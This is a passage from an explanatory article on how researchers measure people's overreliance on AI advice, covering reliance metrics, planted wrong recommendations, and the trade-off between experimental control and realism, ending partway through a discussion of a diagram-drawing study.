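# Measuring overreliance on AI advice with controlled human experiments, and what they lose in realism

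## What is overreliance on AI advice, and why is it hard to observe?

Overreliance on AI advice means following an AI system's recommendation when it is wrong or when a better answer was available. It can arise wherever software proposes an answer and a person makes the final decision, such as when a radiologist reads a scan next to a program's suggested diagnosis, a loan officer sees a predicted risk of default, or a programmer accepts a chatbot's code. Psychologists, aviation researchers and computer scientists study it mainly through experiments. They give participants tasks whose answers the researchers already know, show them AI advice that is sometimes deliberately wrong, and record who follows it.

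Advice here means a recommendation that the recipient is free to reject, and reliance means following it. Advice is correct if it matches the ground truth, the answer set by an experimenter, an expert or a later outcome. People overrely when they follow wrong advice and underrely when they reject correct advice. Appropriate reliance is following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley described the same two errors in people's use of automation, calling too much reliance misuse and too little disuse (recounted in Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*).

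Judging reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right can penalize sensible choices. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. An unsure person who follows the AI has chosen sensibly, yet in the one case in 100,000 where the AI is wrong, the same choice counts as overreliance. They propose judging the strategy instead, so that reliance is appropriate when the AI's expected performance is better than the person's own. Experimenters still commonly judge by outcome because outcomes are easier to record than expectations. The two standards agree when participants can tell that the advice is wrong, and a well-designed experiment gives them the means to do so.

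### Trust and reliance

In the usage that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) traces through the literature, trust is an attitude, a person's expectation that a system will help in an uncertain situation. A researcher can ask about trust in a questionnaire, but reliance shows only in what people decide. An experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two can differ widely, so measuring one can't replace measuring the other.

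In one experiment, psychology undergraduates answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.5. For one group, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and the students saw the correct answer after each. On the fifth question, 61% of this group still adopted the chatbot's answer. Afterwards, they rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at an average of 2.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 in a group whose chatbot had argued for the correct answer in the first four conversations.

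Some of that 61% is noise, because the students had felt unsure about the fifth question, and Jones and colleagues put the rate of switching by chance at about 40%. Not all of it was overreliance either, because on that question the chatbot argued for the correct answer with about half the participants. Still, nobody who saw only the ratings would have predicted the behaviour. Confidence seems to explain part of the gap, since only 35% of the students whom the chatbot contradicted on the fourth question changed their answers, which they had given with high confidence.

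People also rely on AI systems for reasons that have little to do with trust, such as saving time and reducing workload, which Ibrahim and colleagues mention. In interviews reported in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students expressed low trust in AI but relied on it heavily, while they expressed high trust in human experts but relied on them little. A trust questionnaire is therefore a poor measure of overreliance, and researchers have to look at people's decisions instead.

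### The doctor who agrees with the AI

Decisions are also ambiguous evidence of overreliance. Suppose a hospital's records show that a doctor agreed with an AI system on 90% of patients. The doctor may have reached the same diagnoses alone, barely looking at the AI's recommendations. Or the doctor may have checked each recommendation against the evidence and accepted those it supported, or copied most of them without checking. The records would look the same in all three cases.

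A person can agree with an AI most of the time without being influenced by it. If a doctor and an AI each get 95% of yes-or-no diagnoses right, and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 90.5% of patients, because both are right on 90.25% (0.95 × 0.95) and both are wrong on 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05).

The invented figures below describe the three possibilities for 1,000 patients and an AI that is wrong about 50 of them.

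| Doctor | Agrees with the AI | Agrees when the AI is wrong | Correct diagnoses | Correct diagnoses the doctor would have made without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 900 of 1,000 | 3 of 50 | 944 | 944 |
| Checks the advice | 900 of 1,000 | 3 of 50 | 944 | 850 |
| Copies the advice | 900 of 1,000 | 45 of 50 | 860 | 850 |

The hospital's records contain only the agreement figure. With ground truth, a researcher can fill in the next two columns, which show that the copying doctor followed nine in ten of the wrong recommendations. (That doctor is still right slightly more often than without the AI, so a gain in accuracy does not rule out overreliance.) To distinguish the doctor who works alone from the doctor who checks, the researcher also needs the last column, a measure of what each doctor would have decided without advice.

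Researchers need to know the doctor's unaided answer for each patient, not just an average. A doctor and an AI may both misread the same faint shadow on a scan and reach the same wrong diagnosis without the doctor relying on the AI. Under the rule in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), researchers cannot infer reliance when the person's first decision matches the AI advice, but not every study follows this rule. Raees and Papangelis set out the eight combinations of right and wrong for the first decision, the advice and the final decision. An older scoring method counts any wrong final decision after wrong advice as overreliance. A method that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023 excludes the four combinations in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. The misread shadow would therefore raise the doctor's overreliance score under the older method but not under the newer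 one.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also uses the unaided answer to calculate the best result anyone could get by combining the person's information with the AI's. People's actual results can then be compared with that best result.

Overreliance is also hard to observe because only wrong advice can reveal it, and good systems rarely give wrong advice. An AI that is right 95% of the time makes about five errors in 100 patients. If the doctor follows three of those five, the observed rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%, which is too wide to be useful. If the doctor follows 30 of 50 errors, the interval narrows to roughly 45% to 74%. Collecting 50 errors takes 1,000 patients at that accuracy, and 5,000 if the AI is right 99% of the time. A better AI therefore makes overreliance harder to measure from ordinary records, which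 is the main reason experimenters plant errors instead of waiting for them.

Chatbots make reliance harder to observe. A diagnosis is a single recommendation that a doctor accepts or rejects, but a conversation may contain arguments for both options, or a correct conclusion with faulty reasoning. Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether a user who accepts a chatbot's argument but not its recommendation has relied on it. They also point out that a chatbot's influence builds up over many turns, so there is no clear point before the advice arrived. Jones and colleagues addressed this by asking questions with one correct answer and collecting answers before and after the conversation. Their method works for physics puzzles but is much less suited to questions like those about career advice.

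### Origins in psychology and aviation

Two older lines of research had already found ways to fill in the missing columns.

The practice of recording people's answers before they see advice comes from psychology. Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, introduced the judge-advisor system, in which one person (the judge) is responsible for a decision and another (the advisor) only makes recommendations. Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, explains that the system was introduced because research on group decisions mostly dealt with equal partners and research on individual decisions left out interaction, so neither fitted a client with a lawyer or a manager with a staff. In the usual procedure, the judge gives an initial answer, receives the advice, and then gives a final answer.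 The shift between the two answers indicates how much the advice influenced the judge. Judges in these experiments typically give advice too little weight, even when it comes from an expert. People may give AI advice more weight than human advice. In the fourth of Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants sided with an AI adviser 83% of the time and with a human adviser 65% of the time.

Aviation research started from the opposite worry, that crews would rely too much on cockpit computers. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick as the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, reports that eighty students flew a simple simulator in which they tracked a target with a joystick and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red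 zone or the aircraft passed a point on the map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students with the aid knew that it could fail and that the gauges never did.

Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%. They also missed 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six. The unaided group serves the same purpose as the last column in the doctor's table, though only for the group as a whole. The aid was useful overall, since students responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events with it and 84 without it. But a perfectly reliable gauge was on the same screen, so the students overrelied by Fok and Weld's standard as well as by the ordinary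 one. Following an aid that was 94% reliable would have been sensible if they had nothing better to use.

Students' attitudes also differed from their behaviour in this experiment. They followed the aid's errors even though they underrated it, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94%. Still, students who thought it gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them, with a correlation of −0.44, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation between students. The mismatch was greater among airline pilots in a more realistic simulator. According to Aviation Today, virtually all of them shut down an engine in response to a false fire message, after a reminder that five other indicators of fire were available. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

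### Sources of evidence and kinds of validity

Evidence about overreliance comes from three sources. In a controlled experiment, researchers assign people to conditions, such as working with or without AI, and keep everything else as constant as they can. Field data come from people doing their real work, with or without an experimental intervention. Retrospective data are records of past decisions that were not made for the study, such as the hospital records in the doctor example.

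Researchers compare such sources by their validity. Internal validity is the degree to which a study shows that the factor the researchers manipulated caused the difference they measured. External validity is the degree to which a finding holds for other people, tasks, settings and AI systems. Ecological validity is the part of external validity that concerns whether a finding holds in the behaviour's natural setting, for example whether a doctor would act the same way on a ward as in a simulator. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists control groups that secretly use AI as a typical threat to internal validity, and short artificial tasks and samples chosen for convenience as typical threats to external validity.

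Laboratory experiments on advice tend to offer good control but limited realism. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, surveyed studies whose tasks included choosing medicines for fictional aliens. They note that such tasks suit untrained participants and let researchers control confounding factors, but that the results may not carry over to real applications. Of the 22 papers in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and seven used simulated AI, meaning advice that the experimenter scripted and presented as a system's output. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that logs of real chatbot conversations contain what users typed next but leave their private beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved. The split between laboratory experiments and studies of real use predates chatbots. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel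 and colleagues, in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, sorted 143 studies from 2006 to 2020 into two separate streams, laboratory experiments and observational research in organisations.

Researchers may have to give up some realism to gain control, but how much they lose, and whether the loss changes the results, are empirical questions. Laboratory experiments could exaggerate overreliance, because students have little at stake and no training in the task. They could also understate it, because the students studied by Skitka and by Jones and colleagues were warned that the advice could be wrong, and many participants learn the correct answer within seconds, which few doctors do. To find out, researchers need to compare how often professionals at their own work and students in a laboratory follow wrong advice, and whether the same conditions raise or lower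 the rate in both groups.

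## How is overreliance calculated from recorded decisions?

Researchers can compare doctors' overreliance with students' only if they calculate both rates in the same way, and often they do not. One set of decisions can yield a rate of 50%, 41% or 37.5%, depending on which trials go into the fraction. (A trial is one decision by one participant on one item.)

### Three rates from the same 40 trials

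Suppose participants answer multiple-choice questions, see an AI's recommendation, and then answer again. The recommendation is wrong on 40 trials. In the invented results below, participants whose first answer matched the AI's wrong recommendation keep that answer, and nobody who started with a wrong answer switches to the correct one.

| First answer | Trials | Switch to the AI's answer | End with the AI's answer |
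|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24 | 9 | 9 |
| Same error as the AI | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Wrong in another way | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 40 | 14 | 20 |

The simplest measure is the share of wrong recommendations that participants followed, which is 20 out of 40, or 50%. This measures how often a wrong recommendation becomes the final decision. But on six of those 20 trials, participants had made the same mistake before they saw the advice, so the 50% overstates the AI's influence.

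Excluding those six trials leaves 34 in which participants first disagreed with the AI. They switched to its answer in 14 of them, or 41%. This rate measures how persuasive wrong advice is when it contradicts someone, but not how much harm it did, because five of the 14 switches replaced one wrong answer with another.

To measure the harm, a researcher can count only the trials in which the participant's first answer was correct. Participants abandoned the correct answer in nine of those 24 trials, or 37.5%. This rate leaves out the five people who switched from one wrong answer to another, even though the AI clearly influenced them.

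In a task with only two options, anyone who disagrees with a wrong recommendation must be right, so the 41% and 37.5% would be equal, though the 50% would still differ from them.

### What counts as following the advice

Even the simplest measure requires a rule for what counts as following the AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but on a quarter of the meals it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested removing something else.

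Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think before accepting it, which Buçinca and colleagues call cognitive forcing. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw the suggestion immediately removed the ingredient it named 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those with cognitive forcing. The rates for copying both the removal and the replacement were 30% and 26%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Whether cognitive forcing reduced overreliance in this experiment therefore depends on whether the measure includes participants who removed the ingredient the AI named but chose a different replacement.

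### Agreement and switching

Two common measures ignore whether the advice was correct:

- Agreement fraction = final decisions that match the advice ÷ all decisions
- Switch fraction = decisions switched to match the advice ÷ decisions that first disagreed with it

Calculating the agreement fraction and the switch fraction for the invented participants also requires trials with correct advice. Suppose they complete 40 such trials, first answer 24 correctly, and switch to the AI's answer on 12 of the other 16. They then agree with the AI on 56 of all 80 trials, an agreement fraction of 70%. They switch on 26 of the 50 trials where they first disagreed, a switch fraction of 52%. This combines a 75% rate of switching to correct advice with a 41% rate of switching to wrong advice. A participant who switched at random on 52% of disagreements would have the same switch fraction.

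The difference can be large in real data. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked 86 people to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. In one condition, participants first answered alone and saw the AI's judgment only if it contradicted theirs. They switched to the AI's answer in 44% of those cases overall, in 59% when the AI was right, and in 16% when it was wrong. These participants were fairly good at telling correct advice from wrong advice, which can't be seen from the overall switch fraction alone.

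### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed reporting two rates, one for correct advice and one for wrong advice:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = trials on which the person switches from a wrong answer to correct advice ÷ trials on which the person is first wrong and the advice is correct
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = trials on which the person keeps a correct answer despite wrong advice ÷ trials on which the person is first correct and the advice is wrong

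A person who always told good advice from bad would score 100% on both RAIR and RSR. The invented participants have a RAIR of 12 out of 16, or 75%, and an RSR of 15 out of 24, or 62.5%. Subtracting the RSR from 100% gives the share of correct answers they lost, which is 37.5%.

Both rates exclude trials on which the person and the AI initially agreed, even if the person then switched to a different answer. Schemmer and colleagues hesitate to call such a switch reliance at all.

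Researchers need both rates because a change in the advice can improve one and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants who saw explanations with examples had a higher RAIR than those who saw explanations based on features alone, but a lower RSR than those who saw no explanation. The examples seem to have made people more willing to accept advice, whether or not it was correct.

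A fall in both rates means that participants have become worse at telling good advice from bad. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) had 302 participants judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and some received explanations written by ChatGPT. When their bonus depended on answering within 30 seconds, the participants who received explanations corrected fewer of their own errors and also gave up more correct answers. A single measure of how often they followed the AI might not have shown this.

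Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on the same kind of task with 199 participants. Highlighting the words behind the AI's judgment raised RAIR from 30% to 39%, while RSR fell from 72% to 69%, a drop well within chance. They concluded that the highlights had reduced underreliance without simply making people follow the AI more often.

These figures are hard to interpret, partly because participants got only about 55% of the reviews right on their own, where guessing would get 50%. Many of their correct first answers must have been lucky guesses, and giving up a guess is a smaller failure than giving up something one knows. The rates for individual participants also rest on very few trials. Each person saw eight wrong recommendations and would have been right at first on about four of them, so one extra switch moves that person's RSR by about 25 percentage points. Haduong and Smith's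 experiment had only four wrong recommendations in each condition, so the number of correct first answers would be closer to two. Averages over a hundred people can still be informative, but individual scores based on so few trials are mostly noise.

Schemmer and colleagues also use the term "appropriate reliance" unusually, applying it to any combination of RAIR and RSR that produces complementarity, meaning that the person with AI is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. The invented participants would qualify, because they start with 48 correct answers out of 80 and end with 51, while the AI alone gets 40. Yet when the AI contradicts their correct answers, they give up more than a third of them.

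### Why accuracy can hide overreliance

Accuracy can rise while overreliance gets worse. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the prices in used-car advertisements were reasonable. Participants saw an AI's advice with each advertisement and answered once. The advice was correct for 75% of the cars. One group saw only the overall recommendation. Another also saw the AI's separate judgments based on the photographs and the technical details, with an explanation for each.

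| | Recommendation only | Separate judgments and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| Followed correct advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Followed wrong advice | 56.2% | 64.6% |

The fuller display improved the top row, which Mishra and colleagues call appropriate reliance, but participants who saw it mainly agreed with the AI more often. Since the advice was right three times out of four, agreeing more often raised their accuracy. Following more correct advice added 7.2 percentage points, and following more wrong advice took away 2.1. If the AI had been right only 40% of the time, the same changes in behaviour would have lowered their accuracy.

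The increase in following wrong advice is less certain than the increase in following correct advice, because only a quarter of the trials gave wrong advice. On those trials, the differences across all four groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.22). When the groups were combined into people who saw the separate judgments and people who did not, those who saw them were less likely to reject wrong advice (35.8% against 41.9%, p = 0.04).

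Because participants answered only once, nobody knows how many of them would have misjudged the same cars without the AI. The 64.6% is the share of wrong recommendations that participants followed, like the 50% in the invented example, so it isn't comparable with one minus an RSR from another experiment.

### Weight of advice for numerical answers

When the answer is a number, people can follow advice partway. Researchers then often calculate the weight of advice:

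- Weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Someone who first estimates 100, receives advice of 200 and settles on 130 has given the advice a weight of 0.3. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and a weight of 1 means adopting it completely.

The formula is undefined when the first answer equals the advice, and it gives erratic results when the two are close. Averages can also mislead, because a mean weight of 0.5 could come from a group in which everyone compromised or from one in which half the people copied the AI and half ignored it.

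The weight of advice also doesn't show whether someone relied on the AI too much, because it leaves out the true value. If the true value is 200, a person who starts at 100 and gives a weight of 0.25 to advice of 400 ends at 175, much closer to the truth, even though the advice was further off than the first estimate. The best weight depends on how accurate the person and the AI usually are. If their errors are unrelated, neither tends to guess too high or too low, and the AI's errors are typically half as large as the person's, the best weight is 0.8, so a weight of 0.5 would be underreliance.

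### Following too often, or following at the wrong times

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, by Guo and colleagues, applies the same idea to choices between two answers. The framework's best possible result is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information as the person and knows how likely the person and the AI are each to be right.

Suppose a person and an AI disagree about 100 pairs of photographs, and exactly one of them is right each time. Half the pairs are sharp and half are blurred. The AI is right about 45 of the 50 sharp pairs but only 15 of the 50 blurred ones. Always following the AI would give 60 correct answers, and never following it would give 40. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on the sharp pairs and the person on the blurred ones, and gets 80 right.

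Now suppose the person follows the AI on 60 pairs, 30 sharp and 30 blurred, without noticing when it is more likely to be right. This gives 52 correct answers, 28 fewer than the ideal. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the AI exactly 60 times would do so on all 50 sharp pairs and 10 blurred ones, and would get 76 correct answers. So four of the 28 missing correct answers are due to following the AI too often, 60 times instead of 50, and the other 24 are due to following it on the wrong pairs.

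Guo and colleagues call these two costs reliance loss and discrimination loss. In their notation, R is the ideal score (80 here), R<sup>m</sup> is the ideal score at the person's own rate of following the AI (76), and B is the person's actual score (52). They divide both losses by Δ, the most that combining the person and the AI could add to the better of the two alone (80 − 60 = 20):

- Reliance loss = (R − R<sup>m</sup>) ÷ Δ = 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2
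- Discrimination loss = (R<sup>m</sup> − B) ÷ Δ = 24 ÷ 20 = 1.2

Under this definition, a person overrelies if they follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would when the two disagree. This is the standard Fok and Weld argued for, in a form researchers can calculate. The ideal decision-maker in the example therefore does not overrely, even though it follows five wrong recommendations on sharp pairs.

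Designers need to know whether people follow an AI too often or follow it on the wrong questions, because the two problems need different fixes. In a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the AI's answers did not improve their scores, and Bansal and colleagues suspected overreliance. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their scores very little. Following it on the wrong questions lowered them more. Telling these participants to trust the AI less would hardly have helped, but showing them which questions it tended to get wrong might have.

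The framework can also show that an experiment had little chance of finding complementarity. In Lai and Tan's 2019 study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal combination of the two barely improved on the AI alone.

The main difficulty is calculating the ideal score, which depends on how likely the AI is to be right given everything a participant can see. This likelihood is hard to estimate when every item is a different piece of text, because no two trials share the same information. Treating each item as unique makes the ideal decision-maker unrealistically good, since it effectively knows every answer. Grouping similar items makes it somewhat too weak. Guo and colleagues calculated the score both ways and reached the same conclusions. Like RAIR, RSR and the weight of advice, the framework needs the person's unaided answer.

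### Does asking for a first answer change the result?

Experimenters usually get the unaided answer by asking for it before they show the advice, as in the judge-advisor system. This is called the AI-after format, while in the AI-before format the recommendation appears with the question. Answering first may change how people treat the advice, because they may think harder about the question or be reluctant to abandon an answer they have just given. If so, people in experiments that use the more precise measures rely on AI less than they would if the advice appeared with the question.

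To find out, researchers have to compare the formats using a measure that works in both, such as the share of wrong recommendations that participants follow. They cannot use RSR, because participants in the AI-before format have no first answer to keep.

Buçinca and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that answering before seeing the AI's suggestion reduces reliance. One of their three cognitive forcing designs used this AI-after format. The other two made participants wait 30 seconds for the suggestion or click a button to see it. Across the three designs, the rate at which participants followed wrong suggestions fell from 64% to 48%, and the designs did not differ significantly. They reported no separate figure for the AI-after design, so its own effect is unknown.

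A 2021 experiment by Fogliato and colleagues compared the two formats. Online participants read profiles of criminal defendants and predicted whether the police would arrest them again. The researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between the formats. In their reanalysis, Guo and colleagues found that participants in the AI-after format followed the AI at a rate closer to the ideal, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. Fogliato and a different group of colleagues returned to the question in *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of clinical imaging. Kokje and colleagues cite that study to support the view that people may weigh advice differently depending on when they receive it. Swaroop and colleagues also used both formats in their logic-puzzle studies of 2024 and 2025.

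The face-matching experiment by Kokje and colleagues shows how easily the result can depend on the choice of measure. Participants accepted wrong advice in 2.12% of all decisions when it appeared with the photographs, and in 0.9% when it appeared only after they had disagreed with the AI. Kokje and colleagues interpret this as a sign that delaying advice can reduce overreliance.

However, the 2.12% includes people who would have made the AI's mistake anyway, while the 0.9% excludes them because participants whose first answer matched the AI's error never saw any advice. Kokje and colleagues report that those participants account for another 1.92% of decisions, which brings the total to 2.82%.

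The AI was wrong about only three of every 40 pairs, so these small percentages correspond to large shares of its errors:

| Out of 258 wrong AI judgments in each format | Advice with the photographs | Advice only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| First answer already matched the error | Unknown | 66 |
| Switched to the error | Unknown | 31 |
| Final answer matched the error | 73 (28%) | 97 (38%) |

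Participants who answered before seeing the advice did worse on the only measure available for both formats. Kokje and colleagues also found that accuracy on these trials was significantly higher when the advice appeared with the photographs. Participants working alone made the same mistake as the AI 26% of the time (66 of 258), so advice shown with the photographs seems to have added almost nothing to their errors, while advice that contradicted their first answer added 12 percentage points.

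This is an imperfect test of the AI-after format, which normally shows everyone the advice. Participants knew they would see the AI's judgment only if it disagreed with theirs, which may have made each judgment seem more important. There were also only three wrong judgments per person in each format. Still, the result undermines the assumption that asking for a first answer always makes people rely less on wrong advice.

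Another way to avoid this problem is to measure unaided performance in a separate group. Buçinca and colleagues had some participants work without AI. On the meals that the AI got wrong, this group chose the right ingredient to remove 49% of the time, compared with 8% for participants who saw the AI's suggestion immediately and 27% for those with cognitive forcing. The wrong suggestions therefore lowered accuracy by 41 and 22 percentage points, respectively. This method estimates harm without requiring anyone to answer twice, but only for groups. It cannot identify individuals who overrely because it does not show which participants gave up a correct answer.

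### Researchers disagree about which measure to use

In their April 2026 review of 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis sort the definitions of reliance into three views. Ten studies use the traditional view, the older method that ignores the participant's first answer, and ten use the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues. The other two use the dominance view, introduced by Cabitza and colleagues in 2023. This view keeps the cases where the participant's first answer matched the AI's advice, and labels every case by whether the outcome was beneficial or detrimental.

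Overreliance means different things under the three views. Under the dominance view, a person who starts with a wrong answer and switches to correct advice shows "beneficial over-reliance", whereas the other two never count following correct advice as overreliance.

In the invented example, the traditional view also counts the five trials on which participants ignored the AI and kept a different wrong answer, so the rate rises from 50% to 62.5% (25 out of 40). A formula in the review's appendix divides the number of correct answers that people gave up by the number of all trials on which they first disagreed with the AI, including those with correct advice. That gives 9 out of 50, or 18%. Adding more trials on which the AI correctly contradicted people would lower this rate further, even if they gave up just as many correct answers.

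Most of the 22 studies report several measures. Accuracy appears in 16, a rate of overreliance in 13, RAIR in 10, RSR in 9, and the agreement fraction, the switch fraction and a rate of underreliance in 8 each. Twenty studies ask participants for a first answer in at least some conditions, and only four use the AI-before format. The evidence in the review therefore comes mostly from people who had already committed to an answer, and it may not apply to people who see the recommendation first.

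A published rate of overreliance means little unless its denominator is also reported. Researchers can make their results comparable by releasing the participant's first answer, the advice, the final answer and the correct answer for every trial. Others can then recalculate the rate under any of these definitions, except those that also depend on what participants could see.

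## How are deliberately wrong recommendations built into an experiment?

An experimenter who plants wrong advice has to decide how often, when and how badly the AI errs, on which items, what explanation accompanies the advice, and what warning participants get beforehand. Each decision can raise or lower the measured rate of overreliance, even among participants who would behave the same way at work.

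### How often the AI errs

Experimenters usually make the AI wrong far more often than a useful product would be, because they need enough errors to study. If each question takes 41 seconds, a 20-minute session holds about 29 trials. When 40% of the advice is wrong, about 12 of those trials can reveal overreliance. At 2%, participants see an average of 0.6 wrong recommendations each, and more than half never see one.

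Most designs are closer to the 40% end. Liu, Rosenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?*, gave 32 people wearing augmented-reality headsets 20 seconds to choose which of four coffee machines in a building would serve them soonest. Their simulated AI suggested a machine other than the best one in three of eight trials. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked participants to judge three criminal cases from witness testimonies, and their fictitious AI was wrong about one.

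An AI that is wrong this often may not be worth using. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) cites earlier research in which aids that were right less than about 70–75% of the time could leave people worse off than no aid. Frequent errors may also make participants more watchful than they would be at work, which is the more serious problem for realism.

Aviation psychologists studied this first. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people monitoring an automated system caught far fewer of its failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes, and only when participants also had other tasks. Molloy and Parasuraman then included only one failure in a 30-minute session in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996). Participants who also had to track a target and manage fuel were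 worse at noticing that failure than at noticing engine faults under manual control. More of them caught it when it occurred in the first 10 minutes than in the last 10.

The 1996 experiment shows that busy people miss rare failures, but it did not compare one failure with many. An earlier experiment summarised in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019) varied the system's reliability, and people detected more failures when it was less reliable. Even then, they detected fewer than people who did the job manually.

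In the closest test for AI advice, *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024), online workers searched cluttered images for a letter T among similar shapes, while a simulated AI drew a box around any shape it classified as a T. In one experiment with about 200 people, the AI's accuracy ranged from 50% to 95% of the images. When it boxed a shape in an image without a T, participants could see the mistake just by looking inside the box. They answered 97% of these images correctly when the AI was 80% accurate and 89% when it was 90% accurate, and they did significantly worse with the 95% accurate AI than with the 50% accurate one.

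Three later experiments with almost 1,200 people did not clearly replicate this result. In the last of them, participants caught fewer wrongly placed boxes when the AI was 70% accurate than when it was 80% or 90% accurate, the opposite of what the watchfulness explanation predicts. Matzen and colleagues suspect the results differed because of who took part, since only the earlier experiment was restricted to workers with a record of high-quality work.

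Research without AI advice supports the idea that people overlook rare things. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who labelled data missed a larger share of the targets when targets were less common. Experiments in which 25% to 50% of the advice is wrong therefore probably understate how often people follow a good system's occasional errors, but nobody yet knows by how much. Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues point out in *Near-Perfect Automation* (2023) that researchers rarely study systems that are almost always right, even though people will depend on such systems when the stakes are high.

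Experimenters can get around the problem by recruiting more people instead of planting more errors. They could give each participant 28 correct recommendations and one wrong one, an error rate of 3.4%. If 60 out of 100 participants followed the wrong one, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 50% to 70%, which is precise enough to compare with other groups. However, each participant would provide only one yes-or-no result, which is useless for scoring individuals.

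### Which items get the errors

The simplest way to get wrong recommendations is to use a real model's mistakes, but those mistakes cluster on particular items. Matzen and colleagues simulated their AI because the images a real model gets wrong may differ systematically from those it gets right.

Measures of overreliance can mislead when the wrong advice falls mainly on hard questions, as an invented example shows. Suppose people accept advice on 70% of hard questions and 30% of easy ones, whether or not it is right. A model answers 50 questions of each kind and makes 20 errors, all on hard questions. Participants then follow 70% of its wrong advice and only 45% of its correct advice, which wrongly suggests that they favor wrong advice. If the experimenter instead spreads the 20 errors evenly over hard and easy questions, both rates are 50%, which correctly shows that participants can't tell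 good advice from bad.

This kind of clustering seems to affect real data. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants worked on questions about which a model had low confidence. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Participants who rejected a wrong suggestion answered correctly only 28.9% of the time. The questions the model got wrong were hard for people too, so the 61% partly reflects their difficulty and not just the influence of the advice.

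Random placement solves this problem but removes the error patterns that people use in real life to decide what to check. A regular user may learn that an AI struggles with blurred photographs and check those more carefully. When errors fall at random, participants can protect themselves only by checking every recommendation. A compromise is to record a real model's answers to many questions and show participants a selection that overrepresents the wrong ones. The errors are genuine, though more frequent than in real use. Researchers can measure how hard the selected questions are by giving them to a separate group working without AI.

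It may also matter whether the AI fails on things that people find easy. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI 56 on average when it had missed people who were easy to see, 70 to 73 when the people it missed were harder to see, and 95 when it had missed nobody.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether such failures also put people off using an AI. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success would earn them $0.50. Anyone whose bid was at least as high as a randomly drawn price paid that price and used the tool, so participants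 did best by bidding what they thought using it was worth.

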